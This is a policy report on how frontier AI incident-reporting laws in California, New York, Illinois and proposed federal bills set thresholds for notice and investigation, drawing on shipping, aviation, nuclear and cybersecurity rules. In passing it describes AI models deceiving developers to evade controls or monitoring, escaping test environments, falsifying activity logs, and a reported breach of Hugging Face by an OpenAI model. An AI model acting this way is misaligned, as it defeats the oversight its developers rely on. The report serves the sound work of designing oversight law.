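# Separate thresholds for reporting and investigating frontier AI incidents

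## Why first notice and investigation can have different thresholds

An AI incident-reporting law requires companies that develop advanced AI models to tell a public body when something goes wrong with one of them. In the United States, the laws and bills mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The idea comes from older industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine American industries with established reporting systems, including aviation, nuclear power and dams, to see what AI incident reporting could borrow from them.

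The case for extending the practice to AI starts from the limits of prevention. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by California's governor, argues that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious failure. Governments therefore need a way to learn what happens once people are using the models.

A law on frontier AI incidents must set two thresholds: how serious an event must be before the developer has to report it, and how serious it must be before the state may force the developer to hand over evidence. These thresholds can differ, and there are good reasons to set the one for reporting lower.

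### What an incident-reporting law does

Developers do most of the reporting. In California they report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), whose *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report in confidence. Illinois developers will report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports from across the country.

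Wei and Heim define an incident by its effects. It is an event that caused real-world harm (a harm event) or one that could have caused harm and did not (a near miss). They found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and legislators have chosen narrower classes of event. The three state laws and the FRONTIER bill all use the term "critical safety incident", with some differences in what it covers. The FRONTIER bill lists four kinds:

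- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, or unauthorised modification or removal of them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of the model;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

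"Catastrophic risk" here means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of a listed kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

A first notice is a short initial report. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists four items for it: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing the event, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer can write this in an afternoon without knowing the cause.

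What the recipient may do next varies much more. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that California officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and that the report is exempt from public-records requests. This power to share information does not oblige the developer to answer questions. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the California law offers no systematic way to verify compliance. A second federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce inspect records and subpoena witnesses.

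### Two thresholds for two decisions

The notification threshold is the test an event must meet before the developer has to give the state a first notice of it. The investigation threshold is the test a case must meet before a public body may, or must, use investigative powers, meaning legal authority to demand documents, testimony, logs or access to a model.

Bommasani and colleagues propose a general principle that legislators should first say what a policy is for and then choose the threshold that fits. It applies here because notices are meant to spot patterns and give early warning, while compelled evidence is meant to establish what happened in one case, and perhaps who was at fault.

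Wei and Heim report that reporting systems in other industries usually aim either to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable for them. Few attempt both, because the two aims require conflicting designs. A company that expects a fine for what it discloses will disclose less. Wei and Heim therefore suggest building separate systems. The split between notice and investigation is similar, but an investigation can also serve learning when its purpose is to find a cause rather than assign blame.

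### Missing a warning and acting on a false alarm

A threshold that is too high can miss a real warning, while one that is too low can make people act on events that meant nothing. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does, and decision theory shows why that balance differs between notice and investigation.

Suppose an event has probability *p* of being a sign of serious danger. Let *M* be the cost of missing a real warning and *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Ignoring the event costs *pM* on average, and acting on it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting is the better choice when

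*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed warning does 1,000 units of harm and a needless notice does 1, a notice is worth sending whenever the chance of serious danger exceeds about 0.1 per cent. A needless investigation does far more harm than a needless notice, because engineers stop work to gather logs, lawyers review them, officials handle trade secrets, and the company's reputation may suffer over something harmless. If an investigation does 250 units of harm, it is worthwhile only when the chance of serious danger exceeds 20 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but the threshold for investigation is higher whenever a needless investigation does more harm than a needless notice.

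The gap between the two thresholds widens once a notice has arrived. An official who decides not to investigate can still watch for similar reports and reopen the case later, so waiting is less dangerous than it was before the notice. If that halves the loss from a miss to 500 units, the threshold for investigating rises to 33 per cent.

All this assumes that notices continue to require little work and that someone uses them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, disputes both assumptions in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It warns that broad definitions can produce so many reports that officials overlook the serious ones, and that a mechanism for receiving reports doesn't guarantee the capacity to act on them. It would leave most near misses and early signs to voluntary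 sharing.

The concern about volume is valid, but it is a stronger argument against vague definitions than against low thresholds. "Unauthorised access to model weights" is a low threshold because it requires no harm, but it is fairly precise. Voluntary sharing also has a gap, because a warning shared through the Frontier Model Forum may not reach any public body. The Forum has piloted its scheme among member companies and is still exploring how to share with governments.

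Separate thresholds also keep the burden of reporting low. If each notice can lead to subpoenas, the developer will count the expected burden of an investigation as part of the burden of reporting, which weakens the argument for a low notification threshold.

### Severity, materialisation and certainty

"Low" and "high" can refer to three different properties of an event, and laws often run them together.

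Severity is how bad the harm is, or could have been. Materialisation is whether the harm has happened. Wei and Heim describe it as a progression. A hazard is a flaw in the system, and it becomes a situation when it is exposed to the outside world. The incident that follows is either a near miss or a harm event. Certainty is how sure the developer is of the facts.

Suppose a developer finds signs that an outsider has copied the weights of its most capable model. The potential harm is very severe, but none has occurred yet, and the developer is only moderately sure that the weights were copied. Now suppose a customer loses $500 because a chatbot gave a wrong account number. That harm has certainly occurred, but it is small. A law that counts only harm that has already occurred would cover the $500 loss but not the copied weights.

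The definition of catastrophic risk requires the potential harm to be very severe, but the harm need not have happened. The part of the FRONTIER bill on harm from a catastrophic risk requires harm that severe to have happened. The part on loss of control requires neither that severity nor actual harm. By contrast, parts of the notification threshold in California's law require death or bodily injury, according to the California State Assembly's bill analysis.

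A legislature can reduce false alarms by specifying how certain a developer must be that an incident has occurred before it has to report. The FRONTIER bill starts a 72-hour deadline when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and Skadden describes the same standard in Illinois. This standard excludes mere suspicion without requiring an injury. Requiring an injury would also reduce false alarms, since injuries are easy to verify, but it uses harm as a proxy for certainty and so delays notice to the state until someone has been hurt.

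Near misses need the same care. Wei and Heim's definition includes any event that could have caused harm, which might mean thousands of events a day for a widely used model. The near-miss clause in the AI Incident Reporting bill is much narrower. It covers events in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck, or some other circumstance unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented it. The clause does not apply if a safeguard worked as intended, although another part of the bill might still require a report.

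### The four possible designs

A legislature can set each of the two thresholds low or high, which gives it four options. These differ most in how they treat serious events that harm no one, such as when a model gets out of its test environment and staff shut it down before it does any damage.

| Notification threshold | Investigation threshold | After the harmless escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The developer must report, and the state may compel evidence at once |
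| High | High | The developer need not report, and the state has no power to compel evidence |
| High | Low | The developer need not report, but the state may compel evidence if it hears of the escape some other way |
| Low | High | The developer must report, and the state may compel evidence only if the case proves grave enough |

Setting both thresholds low gives officials the most information and the most discretion. It also gives developers a reason to read the definition of an incident narrowly, have lawyers draft every notice, or avoid looking closely at odd behaviour. Investigators would also have to choose among many cases with little guidance.

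The AI Incident Reporting bill covers near misses and does not tie its subpoena power to any level of harm, but it limits how the government could use subpoenas and reports. The subpoenas serve to check whether developers are complying with the bill itself. The government could not use a report to bring an enforcement action over the underlying event, though it could still act on evidence it obtained independently.

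High thresholds for both reporting and investigation keep the law simple. Developers file few reports, nearly all of which matter, and can predict when they will be investigated. But this approach has a weakness that is especially serious for frontier AI. If the event legislators fear would kill more than 50 people, a law that requires reports only after deaths may produce its first report after the disaster it was meant to help prevent.

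A high notification threshold with a low investigation threshold gives officials strong powers but few reports from developers to act on. They would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and victims to learn of incidents, so their attention would depend more on publicity than on danger, and companies could face intrusive demands based on thin evidence. The arrangement has one merit, in that the state need not rely on the developer's judgement of what counts as an incident. Outsiders sometimes disclose incidents before the developer does. After an OpenAI model breached the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face published its account five days before OpenAI did.

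The remaining option combines a low notification threshold with a high investigation threshold. Officials collect notices that take little effort to file, look for patterns, and use compulsory powers only in grave cases. This option is the strongest of the four when their drawbacks are compared, and experience in other industries also supports it, though no American AI law has been in force long enough to test it.

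Separate thresholds can still fail if officials have too little power to investigate between them, as the FRONTIER bill shows. Its notification threshold is low, since three of its four kinds of incident require no harm. At the other end, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after a written finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, or issue a shorter provisional order after a preliminary determination. The bill provides almost nothing in between. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an otherwise favorable commentary, objects that officials would have no subpoenas and no power to demand documents about an incident. They could request a redacted copy of a large developer's annual audit, but the audit may predate the incident by months.

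An order to suspend a model also differs from an investigation because it can stop a danger without revealing its cause. An official who has only a four-line notice may have no means of gathering the evidence that such an order requires. A low notification threshold therefore needs a workable way to open an investigation, and harm cannot be the only ground for opening one. Otherwise the state will have reports of the most alarming near misses but no explanation of them.

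### Laws and bills as of December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, and most of its provisions also take effect on 1 January 2027 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. The US federal measures are still bills. Representative Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which would override the three state laws on incident reporting, went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Both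 bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

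## How shipping, aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity set the two thresholds

American rules for shipping, aviation and nuclear power have for decades separated reporting an incident from investigating it, and cybersecurity law now does something similar. Regulators in these fields have had to settle questions that also arise for AI: who decides that a case is serious, how soon, and on what evidence.

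### Shipping

A ship's owner, master or operator must notify the U.S. Coast Guard of certain accidents as soon as the crew has dealt with the immediate danger. The Coast Guard's *Marine Casualty Reporting on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) contains the current list, which since 30 July has also applied to foreign drilling rigs and other floating units that work offshore. The list includes deaths, the more serious injuries, and property damage above $75,000, counting labour and materials for repairs but not salvage, cleaning or dry-docking. It also includes an unintended grounding, a loss of propulsion or steering, a fire or flood that makes the ship less seaworthy, and a failed fire-extinguishing system, even if nobody is injured and no expensive repair is needed.

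The notice identifies the ship and its owner and describes what happened, where, and any injuries or damage. A written report follows within five days. The Coast Guard estimates that the form takes up to an hour to complete, but some companies said in 2013 that they needed 8 to 12 hours because a lawyer or someone else ashore checked it first. The Coast Guard thinks this is unusual. Even so, a short form can take a lot of work if companies worry about what officials will do with it.

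In 1980 the Coast Guard set a threshold of $25,000 in damage for reporting an accident, reasoning that higher repair costs indicate a more serious accident. It left the figure unchanged until 2018, by which time consumer prices had nearly tripled. For platforms fixed to the seabed, the old figure lasted until July 2026, and the Coast Guard found that it was receiving more and more reports of minor damage as a result. Inflation would lower the real value of a fixed sum in an AI law in the same way unless someone updated it.

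The kinds of event that a reporting rule lists can matter more than the dollar threshold it sets for damage. In 2008 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon flooded and, in a separate incident, lost all power. The operator of a US-flagged rig would have had to report both events to the Coast Guard. Deepwater Horizon's operator did not have to report either, because the rig was foreign-flagged and came under a shorter list. That list covered deaths, some injuries, damage to the main lifesaving or firefighting equipment, and other damage above $25,000. In April 2010 an explosion on the rig killed 11 people and injured 16, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

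The board that investigated the explosion concluded that reports of the 2008 incidents would probably have exposed a systemic failure in how the rig authorised hazardous work. The board was judging with hindsight, and an official who received the two notices might have filed them and done nothing. But without the notices, nobody at the Coast Guard had the chance to ask about the incidents. The Coast Guard proposed a rule to close this reporting gap in 2014 and finished it in 2026, sixteen years after the explosion.

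Above the threshold for notice, the American system has two further steps.

| Test | What follows | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| One of the listed events, including damage above $75,000 | Notice to the Coast Guard, then a written report | The ship's owner, master or operator |
| A "serious marine incident", which includes damage above $200,000 | Drug and alcohol tests for the people directly involved | Their employer |
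| A "major marine casualty": six or more deaths, the loss of a powered vessel of at least 100 gross tons, damage of $2 million or more, or a serious threat from hazardous materials | The Coast Guard notifies the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which may investigate | The head of the Coast Guard |

The U.S. Coast Guard (2018) set the $200,000 figure in a rule to keep up with inflation. The employer must arrange alcohol tests if a casualty is serious or likely to become serious. Alcohol leaves the blood within hours, so waiting for the repair estimate would mean losing this evidence. AI incidents also produce evidence that disappears quickly, such as logs that a company deletes on a schedule. A duty to preserve that evidence could similarly be a step between notice and investigation.

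The highest test is in the U.S. Code's *Marine casualties and reporting*. In 2018, Congress raised its damage figure for a major casualty from $500,000 to $2 million, which is about 27 times the figure for a notice. The matching passage in the Code of Federal Regulations still had the old figure in February 2026, but the statute prevails, and the NTSB's *Office of Marine Safety* page uses $2 million.

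The Coast Guard makes a preliminary investigation of marine casualties, and its head, the Commandant, uses the findings to decide whether a case is major. Three of the statute's tests for a major casualty measure harm. One of these is damage "initially estimated" at $2 million, so the Commandant can decide before the final cost is known. The remaining test, for hazardous materials, requires a serious threat to life, property or the environment, whether or not there has been any damage. Congress left that judgement to the Commandant, with the agreement of the NTSB's chair, because no figure could settle whether a threat is serious.

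Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Marine casualty investigation by the Board*, the NTSB may investigate any major marine casualty. It must investigate if a casualty involves a Coast Guard vessel and a private one and causes a death or $75,000 in damage. The obvious reason for this much lower threshold is that the Coast Guard would otherwise be investigating itself. If the NTSB wants the Coast Guard to investigate a major casualty on its behalf, the Code gives it 48 hours to ask and the Coast Guard 24 hours to reply.

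A separate provision of the U.S. Code also lets the NTSB investigate an accident because it involves a recurring problem, even if no single accident is especially grave. This provision gives the low threshold for notice much of its value, since officials can recognise a recurring problem only if they have heard about the earlier cases.

Few notices lead to a full NTSB investigation. American-flagged vessels had 1,806 reportable casualties in 2024, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. Marine Link's *NTSB Releases Safer Seas Digest 2024* (2025) describes a digest of 34 casualties whose investigations the NTSB completed that year. The two figures do not cover quite the same population, but they suggest that about one in fifty reportable casualties gets a full investigation. In *NTSB's role in marine accident investigations*, Captain James Scheffer, an adviser in the NTSB's marine office, put its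 staff at 21 and its workload at 30 to 40 accidents a year.

The shipping rules complicate the case for a high investigation threshold, because they let the state demand evidence at the low threshold. The operator of a vessel involved in any marine casualty must keep its logs, charts, crew lists and similar records, and must give them to an authorised Coast Guard investigator on request. The high threshold determines when a second, independent agency may commit its scarce investigators. In this report's terms, shipping has a low threshold for a limited investigation and a high one for a full investigation. The FRONTIER bill has no equivalent of the limited investigation.

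### Aviation

Aviation works similarly, but the NTSB receives the first notice itself and has less choice about which cases to investigate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires aircraft operators to notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents.

An accident is an event between boarding for a flight and disembarking in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. Under the regulation, an injury is serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours. Substantial damage must affect the aircraft's strength, performance or flight characteristics and would normally require a major repair. A failure confined to one engine, dents in the skin and damage to the tyres don't count.

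An incident is any other event that affects or could affect safety. That definition would cover a great many ordinary flights, and the regulation instead uses a list to set the threshold for notice. Operators must report an in-flight fire, a malfunction of the flight controls, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays, or a landing on the wrong runway by an airline. They must also report a collision-avoidance alert if an aircraft flying on instruments had to obey it to avert a substantial risk of collision. These events must be reported even if nobody is injured, and the collision-avoidance alert must be reported even though the safety equipment worked.

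Aviation regulators ask for a report of a collision alert because two aircraft came close enough to need the last safeguard. They avoid getting too many reports by excluding alerts that the crew did not need to follow. The near-miss clause in the federal AI Incident Reporting bill takes the opposite approach and excludes cases where a safeguard worked as intended. A legislature could instead follow the aviation model by requiring notice when a final safeguard stops a serious AI event but not when a routine filter blocks a bad request.

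The NTSB added six kinds of incident to the list in 2010, among them engine failures that throw out debris other than through the exhaust. Holland & Knight's *NTSB Amends Reporting Requirements* (2010) explains that the NTSB had lost critical evidence because it was notified of such failures late. Operators already had to report them to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but those reports did not necessarily reach the NTSB in time.

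After the first notice, an operator must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but has to file one for an incident only if the NTSB asks. In both cases the operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and all related records until the NTSB takes them or releases them. Incidents therefore produce little paperwork unless the NTSB decides to look further, in which case the evidence is still available.

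The U.S. Code obliges the NTSB to investigate every accident that involves a civil aircraft. An owner or operator can appeal to the Board against an event's classification as an accident, unless someone died. The NTSB can choose how detailed each investigation is, and it can ask the Secretary of Transportation to gather the facts when nobody has alleged a failure by the government. These options matter because a duty to investigate everything above a threshold can use up an agency's staff time on routine cases. Congress relaxed a comparable duty for railways in 2024. The NTSB no longer has to investigate a passenger train accident that happened at a level crossing or involved a trespasser if no passenger or crew member died or was seriously injured.

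The NTSB must investigate when harm occurs, but it can choose whether to investigate incidents that were only dangerous. It has sometimes used its full powers, including the power to compel evidence, when nobody was harmed. In January 2023, an American Airlines jet crossed a runway at New York's Kennedy airport as a Delta jet was taking off on it. The Delta crew braked in time. The NTSB investigated, and subpoenaed the American Airlines pilots after they declined to give recorded interviews.

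### Nuclear power

A severe reactor accident is so rare that a threshold based on harm would hardly ever apply. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on events further back in the chain. Under its rules as they stood in 2025, before a general rewrite that President Trump ordered that May, the operator of a plant had to report:

- a declared emergency within one hour;
- an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor within four hours;
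- a condition that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job within eight hours.

A fuller written report was due within 60 days. None of the three requires an injury or a release of radiation.

The NRC must then decide whether to send a team and how large it should be. Under its Management Directive 8.3, as it stood in 2025, staff first answer a list of questions, including whether several safety systems failed, whether the plant behaved in a way its designers had not expected, and whether the same fault could exist at other plants. If the answer to any of them is yes, an analyst estimates the event's conditional core damage probability. This is the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the reactor's core, given the equipment that had failed or was out of service.

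Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the electricity grid and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The other generator works, and the core stays cool. The analyst estimates how likely core damage was. If the second generator had a 1 in 50 chance of failing too, and the crew would then have had a 1 in 500 chance of failing to cool the core by other means, the probability of core damage was 1 in 25,000. These numbers are invented, and a real analysis adds up many such sequences, but the method gives officials a probability they can compare with a scale even when the event did no harm.

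| Estimated probability of core damage | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Routine inspection |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Routine inspection or a special inspection |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A special inspection or a larger "augmented" team |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | An augmented team or a full incident investigation team |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | A full incident investigation team |

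The imaginary storm falls in the third row. The head of the NRC's regional office would choose between the two responses in that row, in consultation with headquarters. A full incident investigation team needs the approval of the agency's most senior staff official. The ranges overlap on purpose, because early estimates of such small probabilities can easily be several times too high or too low. Officials use the answers to the first set of questions to choose between two neighbouring options.

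The scale allows a special inspection even when the probability of core damage was only one in a million. The formula in the previous section helps explain why the threshold is so low. If we treat that probability as *p*, an inspection at one in a million makes sense if a reactor accident would cost about a million times as much as a needless inspection. That ratio is plausible, since an inspection might cost a few hundred thousand dollars and a major accident a few hundred billion. The formula fits only loosely, because an inspection takes place after the event and can only help prevent the next one.

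As in shipping, the state has its legal power before an incident reaches the higher threshold. NRC inspectors work at every operating plant and can examine equipment and records without waiting for an incident. The NRC uses the estimate to decide how much effort to add.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity regulators usually receive reports while the company is still working out what happened, so the EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, divides reporting into stages. It applies to organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, indicating, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. It must then send a notification with a first assessment of severity within 72 hours of learning of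 the incident, and a final report within a month of that notification.

An incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. Some events therefore count before they do harm. For cloud providers and certain other digital companies, the European Commission has added numerical thresholds, including an actual or possible direct loss of €500,000 or 5 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Reporting near misses remains voluntary. The company makes the first estimate in every case, although it has an interest in the result and may know very little after a day.

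The threshold for investigation under NIS2 depends mainly on the kind of organisation. National authorities can inspect and audit "essential" entities, such as large energy companies, at any time, and a significant incident can justify an extra audit. They act against "important" entities only after receiving evidence or an indication that the entity has broken the rules. A legislature could draw the same distinction between developers of the most capable models and other developers, so that officials could investigate the companies where a grave incident would matter most without waiting for one to happen.

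In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) gives companies 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident, starting when they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The FRONTIER bill uses the same 72-hour deadline and much the same standard of belief. CIRCIA's threshold is higher than NIS2's in one respect. The incident must have had an actual effect, so a company does not have to report an attack it blocked.

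CIRCIA's subpoena process has an unusual trigger: the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must have reason to believe that a company has failed to report an incident. The director can then ask the company for information. If the company has not answered adequately after 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena, but cannot delegate that decision. A company that reports properly does not face a subpoena under this provision, however bad the incident. For a larger class of "significant" incidents, which threaten matters such as national security or public safety, CISA must review them and publish lessons, but it gets no extra power to compel evidence for the review.

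This arrangement gives companies a strong reason to report. It also deals with companies that stay silent, which a threshold based on severity cannot do because officials cannot judge the severity of an incident they have barely heard of. It is weaker when a company files an honest but uninformative report, because CISA then has to rely on cooperation or on other agencies.

The duty to report under CIRCIA begins only when a final rule takes effect. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 300,000 organisations. CISA missed the statute's October 2025 deadline for a final rule and moved its target to May 2026. Much of the difficulty in writing the rule comes from the number of organisations and the overlap with existing duties. Wei and Heim cite a government count of at least 45 federal reporting requirements for cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies.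 A law for frontier AI would cover far fewer companies, but three state laws and a federal one could soon produce some of the same duplication.

### Thresholds and near misses across nine industries

Wei and Heim studied nine industries, including cybersecurity but not shipping, and found that reporting is generally compulsory for severe harm and tends to be voluntary for near misses. The rules described above fit this pattern only in part. American pilots report near misses to a voluntary system that offers them some protection from penalties, but aircraft operators must also report certain near-collisions. Ship operators must report a loss of steering, and reactor operators must report the failure of a safety system. Industries where a single accident can kill many people require reports of some warning signs, which their rules list individually.

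The case for collecting near misses rests largely on how common they are. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 per cent did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. If near misses and harmful events have the same causes, a regulator that waits for harm misses most of the evidence. A nurse who nearly gives the wrong drug may well have made the same mistake as one who does, but it is less clear that a chatbot's everyday errors have the same causes as a model's escape from its test environment. The ratio therefore supports collecting near misses that resemble the feared event, but is little help in deciding whether to collect others.

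Voluntary reporting has a mixed record. The pilots' system, which NASA runs for the FAA, has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had. Railway regulators copied it, again with NASA as the neutral recipient, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as willing as the airlines. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, and the AI industry has almost no trade unions, whereas unions help run some of the FAA's other programmes. This weakens the case for leaving most near misses to voluntary sharing, as the Frontier Model Forum would prefer.

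Companies also exploit vague or badly drawn thresholds. During investigations by the American road-safety regulator, some carmakers denied that their faults were safety-related, and one later recalled vehicles for the same faults the regulator had identified. Some state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, on the reasonable assumption that a thief could not read it. Companies then stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. An AI law that exempted stolen model weights if they were encrypted would give companies the same opportunity to stay silent.

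Kesari also found that compulsory reports to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent. This is some of the better evidence that a duty to report can reduce harm as well as record it, perhaps because companies took more care when they knew they would have to report. But it concerns ordinary data theft, and there is no comparable evidence for rare disasters. Wei and Heim did not carry out a full cost-benefit analysis, and it is hard to measure how many catastrophes reporting has prevented.

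### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A monetary threshold works for ships because hull damage has a repair cost. The most worrying AI incidents may cause little or no direct financial loss. A developer whose weights have been stolen still has its own copy, and a model that gets out of its test environment for an hour may cost only staff time. Other harms, such as the psychological manipulation and violations of civil liberties that Wei and Heim mention, are hard to price. A damage figure could still help to identify grave cases after the fact, such as a cyberattack that closes a port.

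The NRC's approach avoids pricing, but it depends on detailed models of each plant, with failure rates for pumps, valves and generators drawn from decades of operation. Nobody has a comparable model of how a frontier system might cause a catastrophe, so an estimate of one in 10,000 for an escaped model would be little more than a guess. The first half of the NRC's procedure transfers better to AI because it requires judgement rather than probabilities. Officials can ask whether several safeguards failed together, whether the model did something its developer had not expected, and whether other developers' models might do the same.

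The causes of AI incidents are also harder to reconstruct. Air investigators have wreckage, flight recorders and well-understood physics, but an AI model may respond differently when given the same prompt again, and its developer may have changed or withdrawn it before anyone investigates. Wei and Heim note that the field has no agreed methods for investigating incidents or classifying them. Early notice is therefore more useful, provided that it comes with a duty to keep the logs and the exact version of the model. Full investigations are likely to take longer and establish less than they do in aviation.

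An AI developer may be several companies away from the harm, unlike a ship's master, who is on board when the ship runs aground. A European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim found that 81 per cent of consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer, and 10 per cent told a government agency. When a model is built into another company's product, reports of harm may likewise go to that company and never reach the developer. The shipping and aviation rules, which put the duty to report on the operator, work best for AI incidents inside the developer's own systems, such as theft of model weights or loss of control during testing.

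Finally, the American-flagged fleet has 17,765 vessels subject to inspection, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. Officials will therefore receive too few notices to compile the kind of statistics that shipping produces, and a reader could often guess which company was behind an anonymised notice. But a public body could read every notice closely and telephone the developer the same day, which the Coast Guard could hardly do for every grounding. Concerns about an unmanageable number of reports are based on industries with thousands of operators, and they apply less to frontier AI if the law lists the reportable events as precisely as the aviation rules do.

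## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to report

California, New York and Illinois each list the events that a developer must report, as aviation regulators do. Each list has four fairly precise entries. However, three apply only after an event has injured someone or caused a catastrophe, whereas airlines and shipowners must report many failures that hurt nobody.

The list comes from California's SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, use the same definition of a critical safety incident, word for word.

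### The four kinds of critical safety incident

| Event | Harm that must already have happened | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or removal of them | Death or bodily injury | None |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | On the most natural reading, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | The model must have behaved in one of three listed ways |
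| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | None |
| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring | None | The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

This entry covers stolen weights only if the theft has led to a bodily injury. The injury need not be severe, and a broken wrist would count, but the developer must connect it to the theft. Thieves can run a copied model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what it does. If they use the copy for fraud or sell it to a foreign government, they may never injure anyone in a way that the developer could trace. The same condition applies to tampering. If an employee secretly altered a model to obey hidden instructions, the developer would not have to report the tampering under this entry until the altered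 model had hurt someone.

*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell, mentions unauthorised access and modification in its summary of this entry but omits the injury condition. A reader could easily conclude that developers must report every theft of weights.

The entry on catastrophic harm covers three kinds of conduct by a model. The first is giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a hacker closely directs therefore seems to fall outside the list, even if it does $2 billion of damage, because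 a human was supervising the model. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

The entry is less clear about how much harm must occur. Suppose a model helps someone make a pathogen that kills 12 people before doctors contain it. On the most natural reading, 12 deaths are too few for a catastrophic risk to have come about, so the developer has nothing to report under this entry. But a lawyer could argue that the risk came about when the attack took place, whatever the final toll. A cautious developer would report the attack, but the wording does not clearly require it to.

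None of the three statutes defines "loss of control", and property damage alone does not meet the term's injury condition. If a model escaped its developer's control and caused $900 million in damage to other companies' computers without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control, and the damage would be too small to count as a catastrophe.

### The entry on deception

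Only the entry on deception can lead to a report before anyone suffers harm. It is also the entry with the most conditions.

The model must deceive its developer, not just a user or another company, and must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that escapes its test environment through an overlooked software flaw, without hiding what it is doing, therefore might not qualify.

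The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Developers tempt models to deceive them in some safety tests, and a duty to report every resulting deception would discourage testing. But the exception covers only tests for deception, so it does not seem to apply if a model deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills. This matters because the breach of Hugging Face happened during a security evaluation, as Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*.

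Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statutes do not specify the baseline for that increase, and the developer is the first to judge whether the requirement is met. One company might treat a model that falsified its activity logs as a serious warning, while another might call it a bug and fix it without telling anyone.

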